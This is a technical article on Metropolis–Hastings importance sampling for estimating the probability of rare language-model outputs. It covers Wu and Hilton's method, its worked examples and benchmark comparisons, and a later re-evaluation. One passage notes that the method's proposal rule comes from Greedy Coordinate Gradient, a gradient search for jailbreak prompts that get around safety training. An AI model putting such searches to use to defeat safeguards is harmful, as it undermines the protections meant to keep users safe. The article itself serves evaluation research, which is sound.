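# Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling for estimating rare language-model outputs

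## Rare outputs, importance sampling and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) is a method for estimating how often a language model gives an output too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). MHIS combines two older statistical methods. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then reweights the results to correct for the change in distribution. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm uses a random walk to generate those inputs when direct sampling isn't possible. *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (1953), by Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues, described the original algorithm, and Hastings generalised it in *Monte Carlo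 sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications* (1970).

### The quantity to estimate

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For a given input x, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Chatbots usually pick the next token partly at random, with high-scoring tokens more likely. In Wu and Hilton's setup, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the output M(x) is a fixed function of the input and the only randomness is in which input the model receives.

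Low-probability estimation, in its general form, starts from a model, a precisely stated distribution over inputs and a yes-or-no property of outputs. The task is to estimate how often the property holds when random testing would almost never show it. Wu and Hilton study the case where the property is "the output is this one token". With t for the target token and p(x) for the input distribution, the unknown is

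P = Pr[M(x) = t] = Pr[M_t(x) > M_i(x) for every other token i], with x drawn from p.

Here M_t(x) is the target logit, the score the model gives t on input x. P depends on both the model and the input distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's distributions produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces English words at their usual frequencies but in no grammatical order. A token that is common under one can be extremely rare under the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps this definition and the range of probabilities that Wu and Hilton tested, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

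### Why counting fails

The obvious approach, naive sampling, is to draw n inputs from p, run the model on each and report the fraction that gave t. This estimate equals P on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far from P.

If P = 10⁻⁷ and n = 65,536 (2¹⁶, roughly the number of model calls Wu and Hilton allow each method), the chance of seeing the target token even once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 0.7%. The estimate is 0 in every other run, and a single hit makes it 1/65,536, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is some 150 times too high. No possible estimate is close to P. Wu and Hilton also note that a zero doesn't distinguish between small probabilities, since one would see the same result at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰.

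More draws reduce the error of the counting estimate, but slowly. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, gives the estimate's standard error relative to P as √((1 − P)/(nP)) for n draws, which is close to 1/√(nP) when P is small. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100/P draws, which is a billion for P = 10⁻⁷ and a hundred billion for P = 10⁻⁹.

### Sampling from a different distribution

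Importance sampling replaces p with another distribution q that gives triggering inputs more probability. Write 1[M(x) = t] for a quantity that equals 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Then

P = Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t],

where both sums run over all inputs. The second form only multiplies and divides by q(x), which is legitimate as long as q(x) is above zero for every triggering input that p can produce. But the second form is also an average over inputs drawn from q. So one can draw x₁, …, xₙ from q and compute

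P̂ = (1/n) Σⱼ (p(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)) · 1[M(xⱼ) = t].

If an input is a thousand times more likely under q than under p, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is still correct on average, and it can vary far less from run to run.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, though the reduction depends on the problem. In *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, Biondini (2015) estimates the chance of getting at least 85 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, which is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Simulating the fair coin and counting how often this happens would take more than 10¹⁴ sets of flips for a relative error of 10%. A few hundred sets are enough if one simulates a coin that lands heads 85% of the time and weights each set by its probability under the fair coin divided by its probability under the biased coin.

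The ideal q would be p restricted to the triggering inputs, that is, q(x) = p(x)/P where M(x) = t, and zero elsewhere. Every draw would then be a hit with weight p(x)/q(x) = P, so a single draw would give the exact answer. This q can't be used directly because writing it down requires P, but a good q should approximate it by staying inside the triggering region and keeping the proportions that p has there.

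It also has to reach all of that region. Suppose two separate families of inputs trigger the token, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸ under p, so that P = 10⁻⁷. Suppose also that q samples the first family often but gives the second a total probability of only 10⁻⁶. With 65,536 draws, about 94% of runs include no input from the second family and return roughly 5 × 10⁻⁸, half the true value. The remaining runs usually include one such input, whose weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about eight times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but almost every individual run is wrong. If q gave the second family no probability at all, even the average would be wrong. Owen shows the same failure in an adaptive method meant to find q automatically. When the method was used to estimate the probability that either of two random quantities exceeds a high threshold,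 it moved towards one of the two and gave about half the right answer.

Too crude a tilt also makes the estimate unreliable. In another of Owen's examples, the rare event is that a ten-task software project that should take 15 days takes more than 70. Making all ten tasks four times longer on average did produce overruns, but one simulated project out of 10,000 then carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth about five independent observations. Lengthening only the four tasks on the project's critical path worked and cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200, but it required knowing which tasks those were.

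In MHIS, one can often compute a weight w(x) proportional to q(x), but not the normalising constant Z, the sum of all the weights, which is needed to obtain the probability q(x) = w(x)/Z. One solution is to estimate the constant from the same draws, by dividing the weighted hits by the average of p(x)/w(x). This changes the ideal q. According to Owen, it now places half its probability on triggering inputs and half on the rest, because the denominator must represent the whole of p. The variance can no longer fall to zero, even in theory.

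### The algorithm

A more basic problem is how to sample from such a q. Adding up the weights of all possible sequences is infeasible, because the models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives more than 10¹⁵⁴ ways to fill 33 positions.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this problem by using a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current state. Here the states are inputs, and the chain is designed to visit each input in proportion to q. Besides the weights, the algorithm needs a proposal φ(x'|x), which gives the probability of suggesting x' as the next input when the current one is x. Each step works as follows.

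1. From the present input x, draw a candidate x' according to φ(x'|x).
2. Compute the ratio r = q(x')φ(x|x') / (q(x)φ(x'|x)).
3. Move to x' with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at x, and record x a second time.

The constant Z appears in both q(x') and q(x), so it cancels: q(x')/q(x) = w(x')/w(x). Each step therefore requires only two weights and two proposal probabilities. However, the walk produces samples from q without determining Z, which is needed to compute the importance weights p(x)/q(x). For the ideal q above, w(x) is p(x) on the triggering inputs and Z is P itself, so a walk over that distribution could collect any number of triggering inputs, but their probability would still be unknown.

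Why does the rule work? Imagine a large number of walks whose present positions already follow q, and consider the share of them that moves from x to a different input x' in one step. It is the share at x, times the chance of proposing x', times the chance of accepting:

q(x) φ(x'|x) min(1, r) = min( q(x)φ(x'|x), q(x')φ(x|x') ).

Swapping x and x' leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flow from x to x' equals the flow from x' to x. This property is called detailed balance. It ensures that no input gains or loses probability overall, so the walks still follow q after the step, which makes q a stationary distribution of the Markov chain. For the walk to converge to q from any starting point, it must also be able to get from any input to every other input that has nonzero probability under q, in some number of steps.

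We can check the arithmetic with two inputs, A with weight 1 and B with weight 4, so that q is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. From A, the rule proposes B with probability 0.5, and from B it proposes A with probability 0.25. Otherwise, it proposes the current input again.

| | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of walks at the start | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the proposal | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ratio r | (4 × 0.25)/(1 × 0.5) = 2 | (1 × 0.5)/(4 × 0.25) = 0.5 |
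| Probability of acceptance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flow | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the tally left out the repeated entries after rejections, B would appear only 3.5 times as often as A, instead of the 4 times the weights require.

### Burn-in and mixing

Detailed balance guarantees that the walk eventually visits inputs in the proportions that q prescribes, but this may take many steps. Mixing is how quickly it happens. In the two-input example, a walk that starts at A has a 50% chance of being at A after one step, 31% after two and 24% after three, approaching 20%. Early states reflect the starting point more than they reflect q, so practitioners discard an initial stretch, the burn-in. Slow mixing also makes successive states resemble each other, so n steps carry less information than n independent draws. Even in the two-input example, which mixes fast, 1,000 steps carry only about as much information as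 450 independent draws.

In his introduction *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, Robert (2015) compares the walk to a museum visitor in a blackout who can eventually see all of a painting by moving a small torch across it. His experiment uses a one-dimensional distribution with several separate peaks and draws proposals from an interval around the current point. When the interval reached 1 unit either way, the walk accepted about half its proposals and reproduced the distribution well in 10,000 steps. When it reached only 0.1, the walk accepted more than 90% but explored a single peak, which shows that a high acceptance rate can mean the steps are too short.

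A stuck walk is dangerous because its estimate can look precise. Hastings used the method to estimate the mean of a standard normal distribution, which is 0, with a walk that started at 1 and took very small steps. After 1,000 steps, the estimate was 1.001, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.002. The error estimate was small because it was computed from the walk's own variation, and the walk had barely left its starting point. Likewise, when estimating rare outputs, a walk that reaches one family of triggering inputs and never crosses to another will give a steady estimate that is too low.

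### From symmetric to asymmetric proposals

Metropolis and colleagues wanted to calculate the pressure of a substance made of interacting particles. In classical statistical physics, each arrangement of the particles has a weight that shrinks exponentially as its energy rises, and measurable properties are weighted averages over all arrangements. Placing the particles at random fails much as counting fails for rare outputs, because nearly every random arrangement has negligible weight when the packing is dense. So they moved one particle at a time. They always accepted a move that lowered the energy, and they accepted a move that raised it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new arrangement's weight to the old one's.

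Their test case was 224 rigid discs in a square, simulated on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos. Discs cannot overlap, so the rule was simply to undo any move that caused an overlap, which happened about half the time. Moving every disc once took about three minutes. They discarded nearly sixteen such rounds to remove the effect of the regular starting pattern, then kept the next 48 to 64. Each point on the pressure curve took four or five hours and had an average error of about 3%. The results agreed with existing theory at high and low density, where that theory was reliable.

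In that scheme a disc was equally likely to land anywhere in a small square centred on its old position. A move and its reverse therefore had the same proposal probability, φ(x'|x) = φ(x|x'), and the acceptance probability was just min(1, q(x')/q(x)). Hastings allowed the two proposal probabilities to differ and included them in the ratio to compensate. Without them, the two-input walk above would accept every proposed move from A to B and a quarter of those back, and would wrongly visit B eight times as often as A. *Computing Bayes* (2022), a history of Bayesian computation, credits Hastings with turning a tool for particular integrals in physics into a general one, and with stressing from the outset that the normalising constant is unnecessary. The 1970 paper also describes importance sampling by random walk, which runs the chain on an altered distribution and reweights the results, following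 an earlier suggestion by the physicist Lloyd Fosdick.

MHIS needs the version that allows asymmetric proposals. Wu and Hilton's proposals favour replacement tokens that look likely to raise the target logit, so a step towards a triggering input is usually more likely to be proposed than the step back. Under the 1953 rule, such a walk would converge to a distribution other than q, and the weights p(x)/q(x) would be wrong for its samples.

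## How the method searches inputs and computes an estimate

MHIS needs a distribution q that makes triggering inputs common and whose weights are cheap to compute. Wu and Hilton multiply the original distribution by an exponential function of the target logit:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) over all inputs.

If two inputs are equally likely under p, but the target logit of one is higher by T, then q makes that one e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. A high temperature T therefore keeps q close to p, and a low one concentrates q on the inputs with the highest target logits. As Wu (2025) notes in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, T is unrelated to the temperature used to sample from the model. The reason Wu gives for the exponential form is that, among all distributions, this q maximises the average target logit minus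 a penalty for departing from p. The penalty is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

The target logit depends on the whole input, so q can favour combinations of tokens as well as single tokens. The logit is an imperfect score, though, because an input that raises all the logits together gains probability under q without bringing the model any closer to outputting t.

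### A two-token example

The steps are easier to follow in a made-up problem small enough to solve exactly. Each input has two positions, and each position independently holds "b" with probability 0.01 and "a" otherwise. The target logit is 8 for "bb" and 0 for the other three inputs, while the highest competing logit is always 5. The model therefore outputs t only on "bb", so P = 0.01² = 10⁻⁴.

At T = 1, "bb" has weight 10⁻⁴ × e⁸ ≈ 0.298 and the other inputs together have weight 0.9999, so Z ≈ 1.298 and "bb" has a probability of about 23% under q. Each "bb" drawn from q then carries an importance weight of p/q = 4.35 × 10⁻⁴, and 0.23 × 4.35 × 10⁻⁴ recovers P = 10⁻⁴. In a real problem, the method has to draw samples with a random walk and estimate Z from them.

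### Proposing the next input

From the present input x, the walk generates a candidate x' as follows.

1. Pick one of the k positions, i, with equal probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit at that position. This gives one number g(v) for every token v in the vocabulary.
3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(g(v)/T), where pᵢ is the original distribution of tokens at position i.
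4. Put v at position i and leave the rest of x alone.

Tokens are discrete, so a gradient can't be taken with respect to them directly. The usual solution is to write each position as a list with one entry per vocabulary token, 1 for the token present and 0 for the rest. The model's calculations also work for fractional entries, so one can compute g(v), the rate at which the target logit changes as the entry for token v increases. The difference g(v) − g(xᵢ) estimates how much the target logit would change if v replaced the present token xᵢ. A single backward pass gives these estimates for the whole vocabulary, whereas trying each replacement would take tens of thousands of model calls.

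Wu and Hilton adapted this rule from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak search needs only one prompt that works, whereas an estimate needs inputs in known proportions. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, Hilton contrasts finding such a prompt with covering the space of triggering inputs broadly. The factor pᵢ(v) in the proposal helps by keeping implausible tokens rare unless the gradient strongly favours them. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that the proposal is also efficient to sample because it treats token positions independently.

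Gradient-guided proposals on discrete inputs predate MHIS. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) uses a linear approximation to choose both which position to change and what to put there, then applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule. MHIS instead chooses the position at random.

In the two-token example, let b₁ be 1 if the first position holds "b" and 0 if it holds "a", and define b₂ the same way for the second position. One natural way to extend the target logit to fractional values is 8·b₁·b₂. The gradient for "b" at the first position is then 8·b₂, which is zero at "aa", so the proposal in the first step follows p alone and suggests "b" only 1% of the time. Once one position holds "b", the gradient for "b" at the other is 8, and the proposal picks "b" there with probability 0.01e⁸/(0.01e⁸ + 0.99), or 97%.

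A walk at "aa" takes 100 steps on average to get its first "b". It then has about an even chance of reaching "bb" before it returns to "aa", because it is just as likely to select the position that already holds "b", and replace it, as the other one. Reaching "bb" from "aa" takes 204 steps on average, compared with about 10,200 for a walk that draws its replacements from p alone.

According to *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022), the general weakness is that linear approximations cannot account for interactions between positions. *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds that a discrete function may have no natural continuous extension with useful gradients, and introduces a proposal that doesn't need one. At "aa", however, even a perfect estimate for every single-token change would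 not help, because neither change moves the target logit. Only a proposal that considered both tokens at once could detect the advantage of "bb".

### Accepting or rejecting it

The walk moves to x' with probability min(1, r), where

r = (pᵢ(x'ᵢ)/pᵢ(xᵢ)) · exp((M_t(x') − M_t(x))/T) · φ(x|x')/φ(x'|x).

The product of the first two factors is q(x')/q(x). The terms for unchanged positions cancel, and so does Z. The last factor requires the gradient at x' as well as at x, because the probability of proposing the return move depends on the gradient at x'.

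Substituting the proposal into this formula shows what the test does. Let g and g' be the gradients at position i for x and x', and let N and N' be the sums that normalise the two sets of replacement probabilities. The token probabilities cancel, which leaves

r = exp((M_t(x') − M_t(x) − g(x'ᵢ) + g'(xᵢ))/T) · N/N'.

If the target logit were linear in the token at position i, g and g' would be the same, the exponent would be zero and r would be 1. Rejections therefore come from errors in the linear approximation. The two-token walk never rejects a move, because 8·b₁·b₂ is linear in each position separately.

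A misleading gradient can waste steps, but the acceptance test prevents it from changing the distribution to which the walk converges. For example, adding 3·b₁·(1 − b₁) to the target logit doesn't change its value at any real input, where b₁ is 0 or 1, but it makes the gradient for "b" at the first position 3 when the input is "aa". When the walk selects that position, it now proposes "b" 17% of the time instead of 1%. The acceptance probability falls to 6%, so the walk still makes the change about 1% of the time.

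### The schedule

Each estimate uses 32 independent walks, each starting from a random draw from p. Every walk takes 1,024 burn-in steps and then 2,048 recorded steps, so the 32 walks take 98,304 steps and record 65,536 inputs. The inputs in Wu and Hilton's experiments are 21 to 34 tokens long, so a walk selects each position roughly 30 to 50 times during burn-in.

This is more than enough for the two-token example at T = 1. Walks reach "bb" many times and stay for about 31 steps each time. Successive inputs are so similar that the 65,536 recorded steps estimate the share of "bb" only about as precisely as 710 independent draws from q would. The estimate of P has a standard error of about 9%, compared with 39% for counting hits in 65,536 draws from p.

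The schedule would be too short if the target logit rose to 8 only for three "b"s in a row. P would then be 10⁻⁶, and a walk would have to place two tokens without help from the gradient. The first hit would take about 15,600 steps on average, so only around six of the 32 walks would reach one before the run ended. More generally, Robert warns that changing one component at a time induces higher correlations between the components, which slows the walk's convergence and, in extreme cases, prevents it.

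### The simpler method, ITGIS

Wu and Hilton's other importance sampling method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), needs no walk. Its q keeps the positions independent and changes the probability of each token separately:

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where sᵢ(v) is the gradient for token v at position i, averaged over inputs drawn from q. Since q depends on s and s depends on q, the algorithm begins with q = p and alternates between them. It draws 256 inputs from the current q, uses their gradients to update a moving average of s, and recomputes q. It does this 256 times, and the final estimate is the average of the importance sampling estimates from all the batches. One can compute every weight p(x)/q(x) exactly, because each qᵢ is just a list of probabilities that one can normalise by adding it up.

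However, such a q can't represent combinations of tokens. Wu's example is a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. In the two-token problem at T = 1, the score for "b" at either position is 8 times the probability of "b" at the other. This score starts at 0.08, which is too small to change q much, and the probability of "b" settles at 0.0109. "bb" then makes up 0.0119% of the draws instead of 0.01%, or about 7.8 hits in 65,536 instead of 6.6.

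A much better solution exists in which "b" has probability 0.954 at each position. The gradients would keep it at that value, and 91% of draws would be "bb". But the updates move towards this solution only if the probability starts above about 0.65, and ITGIS starts it at 0.01.

### Turning the walk into an estimate

The importance weight in MHIS is p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T), so the estimate needs Z. Averaging exp(−M_t(x)/T) over q gives

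Σ q(x) · exp(−M_t(x)/T) = Σ p(x)/Z = 1/Z.

The recorded inputs are approximately samples from q, so their average of exp(−M_t/T) estimates 1/Z at no extra cost. Putting this into the importance sampling formula cancels the number of samples and leaves a ratio:

P̂ = Σⱼ exp(−M_t(xⱼ)/T) · 1[M(xⱼ) = t] / Σⱼ exp(−M_t(xⱼ)/T).

If the two-token walks visited inputs in exactly the right proportions, about 15,051 of the recorded inputs would be "bb" and 50,485 would be something else. Each "bb" has weight e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.000335, and each of the others has weight 1. The total weight of the "bb" inputs divided by the total weight of all inputs is 5.05/50,490, or 10⁻⁴.

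The last line of Wu and Hilton's pseudocode, which Wu repeats, appears to invert the weight. It multiplies each hit by exp(M_t/T)/Z, which is q/p, and would give an impossible probability of about 527 in this example. The formula in their text correctly uses p/q.

The ratio always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if no recorded input triggers t and 1 if every recorded input does, whatever the value of P. With a single independent draw from q in the two-token example, it would be 1 with probability 23% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.23. With two draws, the average would still be about 0.05. So the estimate is biased even when the samples follow q perfectly. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, explains that ratio estimates of this kind are generally biased, though the bias typically becomes negligible as the sample grows. Owen also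 shows that using two separate samplers can remove the lower limit on the variance of these estimates. That requires knowing at least the ratio of the samplers' normalising constants, which a random walk doesn't provide.

### What the temperature changes

The temperature decides whether this bias matters. For the two-token example:

| T | Share of q on "bb" | Weight of each "bb" | Average steps from "aa" to "bb" | Average steps before leaving "bb" |
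|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54% | 1.84 × 10⁻² | 384 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 23% | 4.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 204 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 201 | 90,000 |

T = 0.5 would work very well if Z were known, since nearly every draw is a hit with a weight close to P, but it works very badly when Z is estimated from the walk. In about 83% of runs, all 32 walks reach "bb" before recording starts, and in nearly half of those runs no walk leaves "bb" during the 65,536 recorded steps. About 40% of runs therefore return an estimate of 1 for a probability of 10⁻⁴. A single recorded input other than "bb" would lower the estimate to 0.0073, still 73 times too high, and about 74 such inputs are needed for the right answer.

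Inputs with a low target logit are rare in the walk but dominate the average that estimates 1/Z. This calculation is the harmonic mean estimator, which statisticians use to compute normalising constants in Bayesian problems. *Estimation of ratios of normalizing constants using stochastic approximation* (2024) notes that the estimator tends to overestimate the constant and can have infinite variance. The variance can't be infinite over a finite set of inputs with finite logits, but in the 40% of runs described above, the estimate of Z is about 10,000 times too high. Estimating Z from fresh draws from p wouldn't avoid the problem, because "bb" accounts for 99.9% of Z at T = 0.5 and the draws would have to find this rare input by chance.

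Wu and Hilton report that how they estimated the constant Z mattered little in practice, because most of the error came from other steps. The two-token example is consistent with this at T = 1, where the standard error is about 2% for the estimate of Z and about 7% for the share of hits. At T = 0.5, however, nearly all the error comes from the estimate of Z. Their remark is plausible for the temperatures they used, because they chose them based on the accuracy of the final estimates, which would tend to rule out temperatures where the estimate of Z is badly wrong.

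Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and kept the one with the lowest error on 100 randomly chosen tokens. These tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so they were more common than those in the actual test, and ordinary counting can measure them with ten million draws or fewer. They repeated the search for every input distribution, model size and importance sampling method. The temperatures chosen for MHIS ranged from 0.67 to 3.34.

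A temperature that suits more common tokens may be too high for rarer ones, and Wu and Hilton expect that tuning on more and rarer tokens would improve the results moderately. The best q for a ratio estimate puts about half its probability on triggering inputs, which in the two-token example happens at T ≈ 0.87. If "b" had probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, P would be 10⁻⁶ and the best temperature would be about 0.58. But lowering T wouldn't shorten the blind first step. A walk would take about 2,000 steps on average to reach "bb", and about 60% of walks would still not have reached it when recording began.

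## How accurate the estimates are, and how later samplers handle longer outputs

Checking an estimate of 10⁻⁸ requires a reliable value to compare it with, so Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three transformers small enough to run billions of times, with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of eight input distributions, they drew 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often the model output each token. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one, so they used all of them. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ model calls.

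Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after finalizing the designs, to avoid tailoring the methods to the test. The results were similar on both sets of four.

The reference values also have sampling error. At P = 10⁻⁹, 2³² draws produce only about four hits on average, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

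### Two methods that do not search

Wu and Hilton compared MHIS and ITGIS with Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which does not need to find a triggering input. QLD runs the model on 2¹⁶ inputs from p and records the activation vector from which the model computes its logits. It transforms these vectors so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each one into a part along the direction that leads most directly to the region where t has the highest logit, and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives 2³² synthetic vectors, and the estimate is the share of these for which t has the highest logit. If both parts contribute equally to the output, about 1/√P samples are enough, or 10,000 for P = 10⁻⁸. However, QLD treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point,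 and it remained worse than the importance sampling methods. Wu and Hilton also included a simple Gaussian baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit and extrapolates how often the gap would close.

### The score and the fit

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss:

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

The loss is zero when P̂ = P and depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It penalises underestimates more heavily, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of P minimises their expected loss by reporting their expected value of P.

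An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate P̂ with aP̂ᶜ + b before scoring, where b turns zeros into a small positive number. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution, and scored each token using values fitted to the other tokens. The fit also removes consistent errors, so a method whose estimates were always 100 times too high could still score perfectly.

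These are the average losses over the eight distributions, where lower is better. The best constant stands in for naive sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, MHIS's loss of 1.48 would mean they were all 3.8 times too low or all 11 times too high. The best constant's loss of 2.62 would mean 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high. MHIS is therefore clearly informative but not precise, even after a correction based on known answers. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by the squared error of the logarithm, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and the ranking stayed the same. On that measure, MHIS at four layers is typically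 off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for the best constant.

Scores vary widely around the averages. At four layers, MHIS scored 0.55 on "icl", 2.19 on "spanish" (Spanish tokens in random order) and 2.30 on "camel" (capitalised words from Python code). ITGIS did better than MHIS on the last two, and even QLD did better on "spanish".

ITGIS and QLD get worse as the models get deeper, while MHIS stays at about the same level. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being harder to approximate with linear functions and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent. The "icl" results fit this explanation well. Those inputs pair letters with words, as in "A for American R for Return", and end with a letter and "for", so predicting the next word can involve matching that letter to an earlier one. From one layer to four, the loss on "icl" rose from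 0.80 to 2.30 for ITGIS and fell from 1.23 to 0.55 for MHIS. The evidence for a general trend is still limited, because the test included only three small models and the average advantage of MHIS over ITGIS at four layers is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.28 across the eight distributions.

MHIS also takes a lot of computation when there are many targets, because each token needs its own walks, whereas QLD reuses the same 2¹⁶ activation vectors for all of them. For 256 tokens, MHIS takes about 25 million steps, far fewer than the 4.3 billion draws behind the reference values. But covering all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary would take 4.7 billion steps, each with a gradient calculation, so drawing the 4.3 billion inputs and counting would take less computation. MHIS therefore makes sense only when one already knows which few outputs matter.

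### A second test, without the fit

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu object that the fit requires the true probabilities of rare tokens. Nobody would have these in deployment, since they are what the method is supposed to estimate. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test with the same models, distributions and temperatures, but scored the raw estimates. To keep the penalty for a zero finite, they used a new loss:

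P^(α−2) · ∫ (u − P)(u + ε)^(−α) du, with u running from P to P̂.

The small constant ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor receive about the same penalty. At α = 2, the underestimate receives the larger penalty, and the loss would be exactly the Itakura–Saito loss if ε were zero.

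The table gives the average losses that Parulekar and Liu report. GA-AMLS is their own method.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |

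ITGIS again gets worse with depth and falls behind MHIS at four layers, so that pattern does not depend on the fit. But both now score far worse than QLD, which they had beaten in the 2024 test. The main reason is that MHIS and ITGIS often find no triggering input for the rarest tokens and return zero. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse than it was, which may explain part of the change.

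Parulekar and Liu say these zeros are frequent but don't give a rate, and it can't be worked out from the average losses. At α = 2, a zero adds a loss of about 300,000 for a token with P = 10⁻⁷ and 30 million for one with P = 10⁻⁵. An average loss of 300,000 could come from zeros on every token at 10⁻⁷ or on 1% of tokens at 10⁻⁵. The loss from a zero also depends heavily on ε, so the MHIS scores partly reflect the choice of ε. A zero from MHIS is not good evidence that an output is rarer than 10⁻⁹.

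GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting) avoids most of these zeros by working with activation vectors instead of inputs. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and scores each by the target logit minus the largest other logit. It keeps the top 40%, copies them to restore the original number, and moves the copies with a form of Metropolis–Hastings that rejects any move that would put the score below the current cutoff. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats until the target token has the largest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. About 18 rounds are enough to reach a probability of 10⁻⁷, because 0.4¹⁸ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸.

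The better method depends on the loss. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS does better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD does better on all three, because it tends to overestimate and that loss penalizes overestimates lightly. The advantage of GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 is also less certain than the averages suggest, because GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently when Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the noisiest reference values.

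GA-AMLS's estimates are also imprecise. Its best average, 17, is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110. Repeating the runs wouldn't help much, since GA-AMLS gives nearly the same answer for a given token each time. The more likely source of error is the formula it uses to describe how activations are distributed. When Parulekar and Liu tested this on twelve tokens from the hexadecimal distribution, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with their standard heavy-tailed formula, and 92% were with a normal distribution. GA-AMLS can also reach activation vectors that no real input produces. It takes three to seven times as long per token as MHIS or ITGIS.

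### From single tokens to whole responses

All of these tests concern a single output token. For a model that writes longer responses with some randomness, the probability of a response with a given property is

P = Σ p(x) · h(x),

where h(x) is the chance that the response to prompt x has the property. In Wu and Hilton's setup, h(x) is always 0 or 1, so all the randomness is in the input. Several newer methods fix the prompt and estimate h(x), where all the randomness is in the output.

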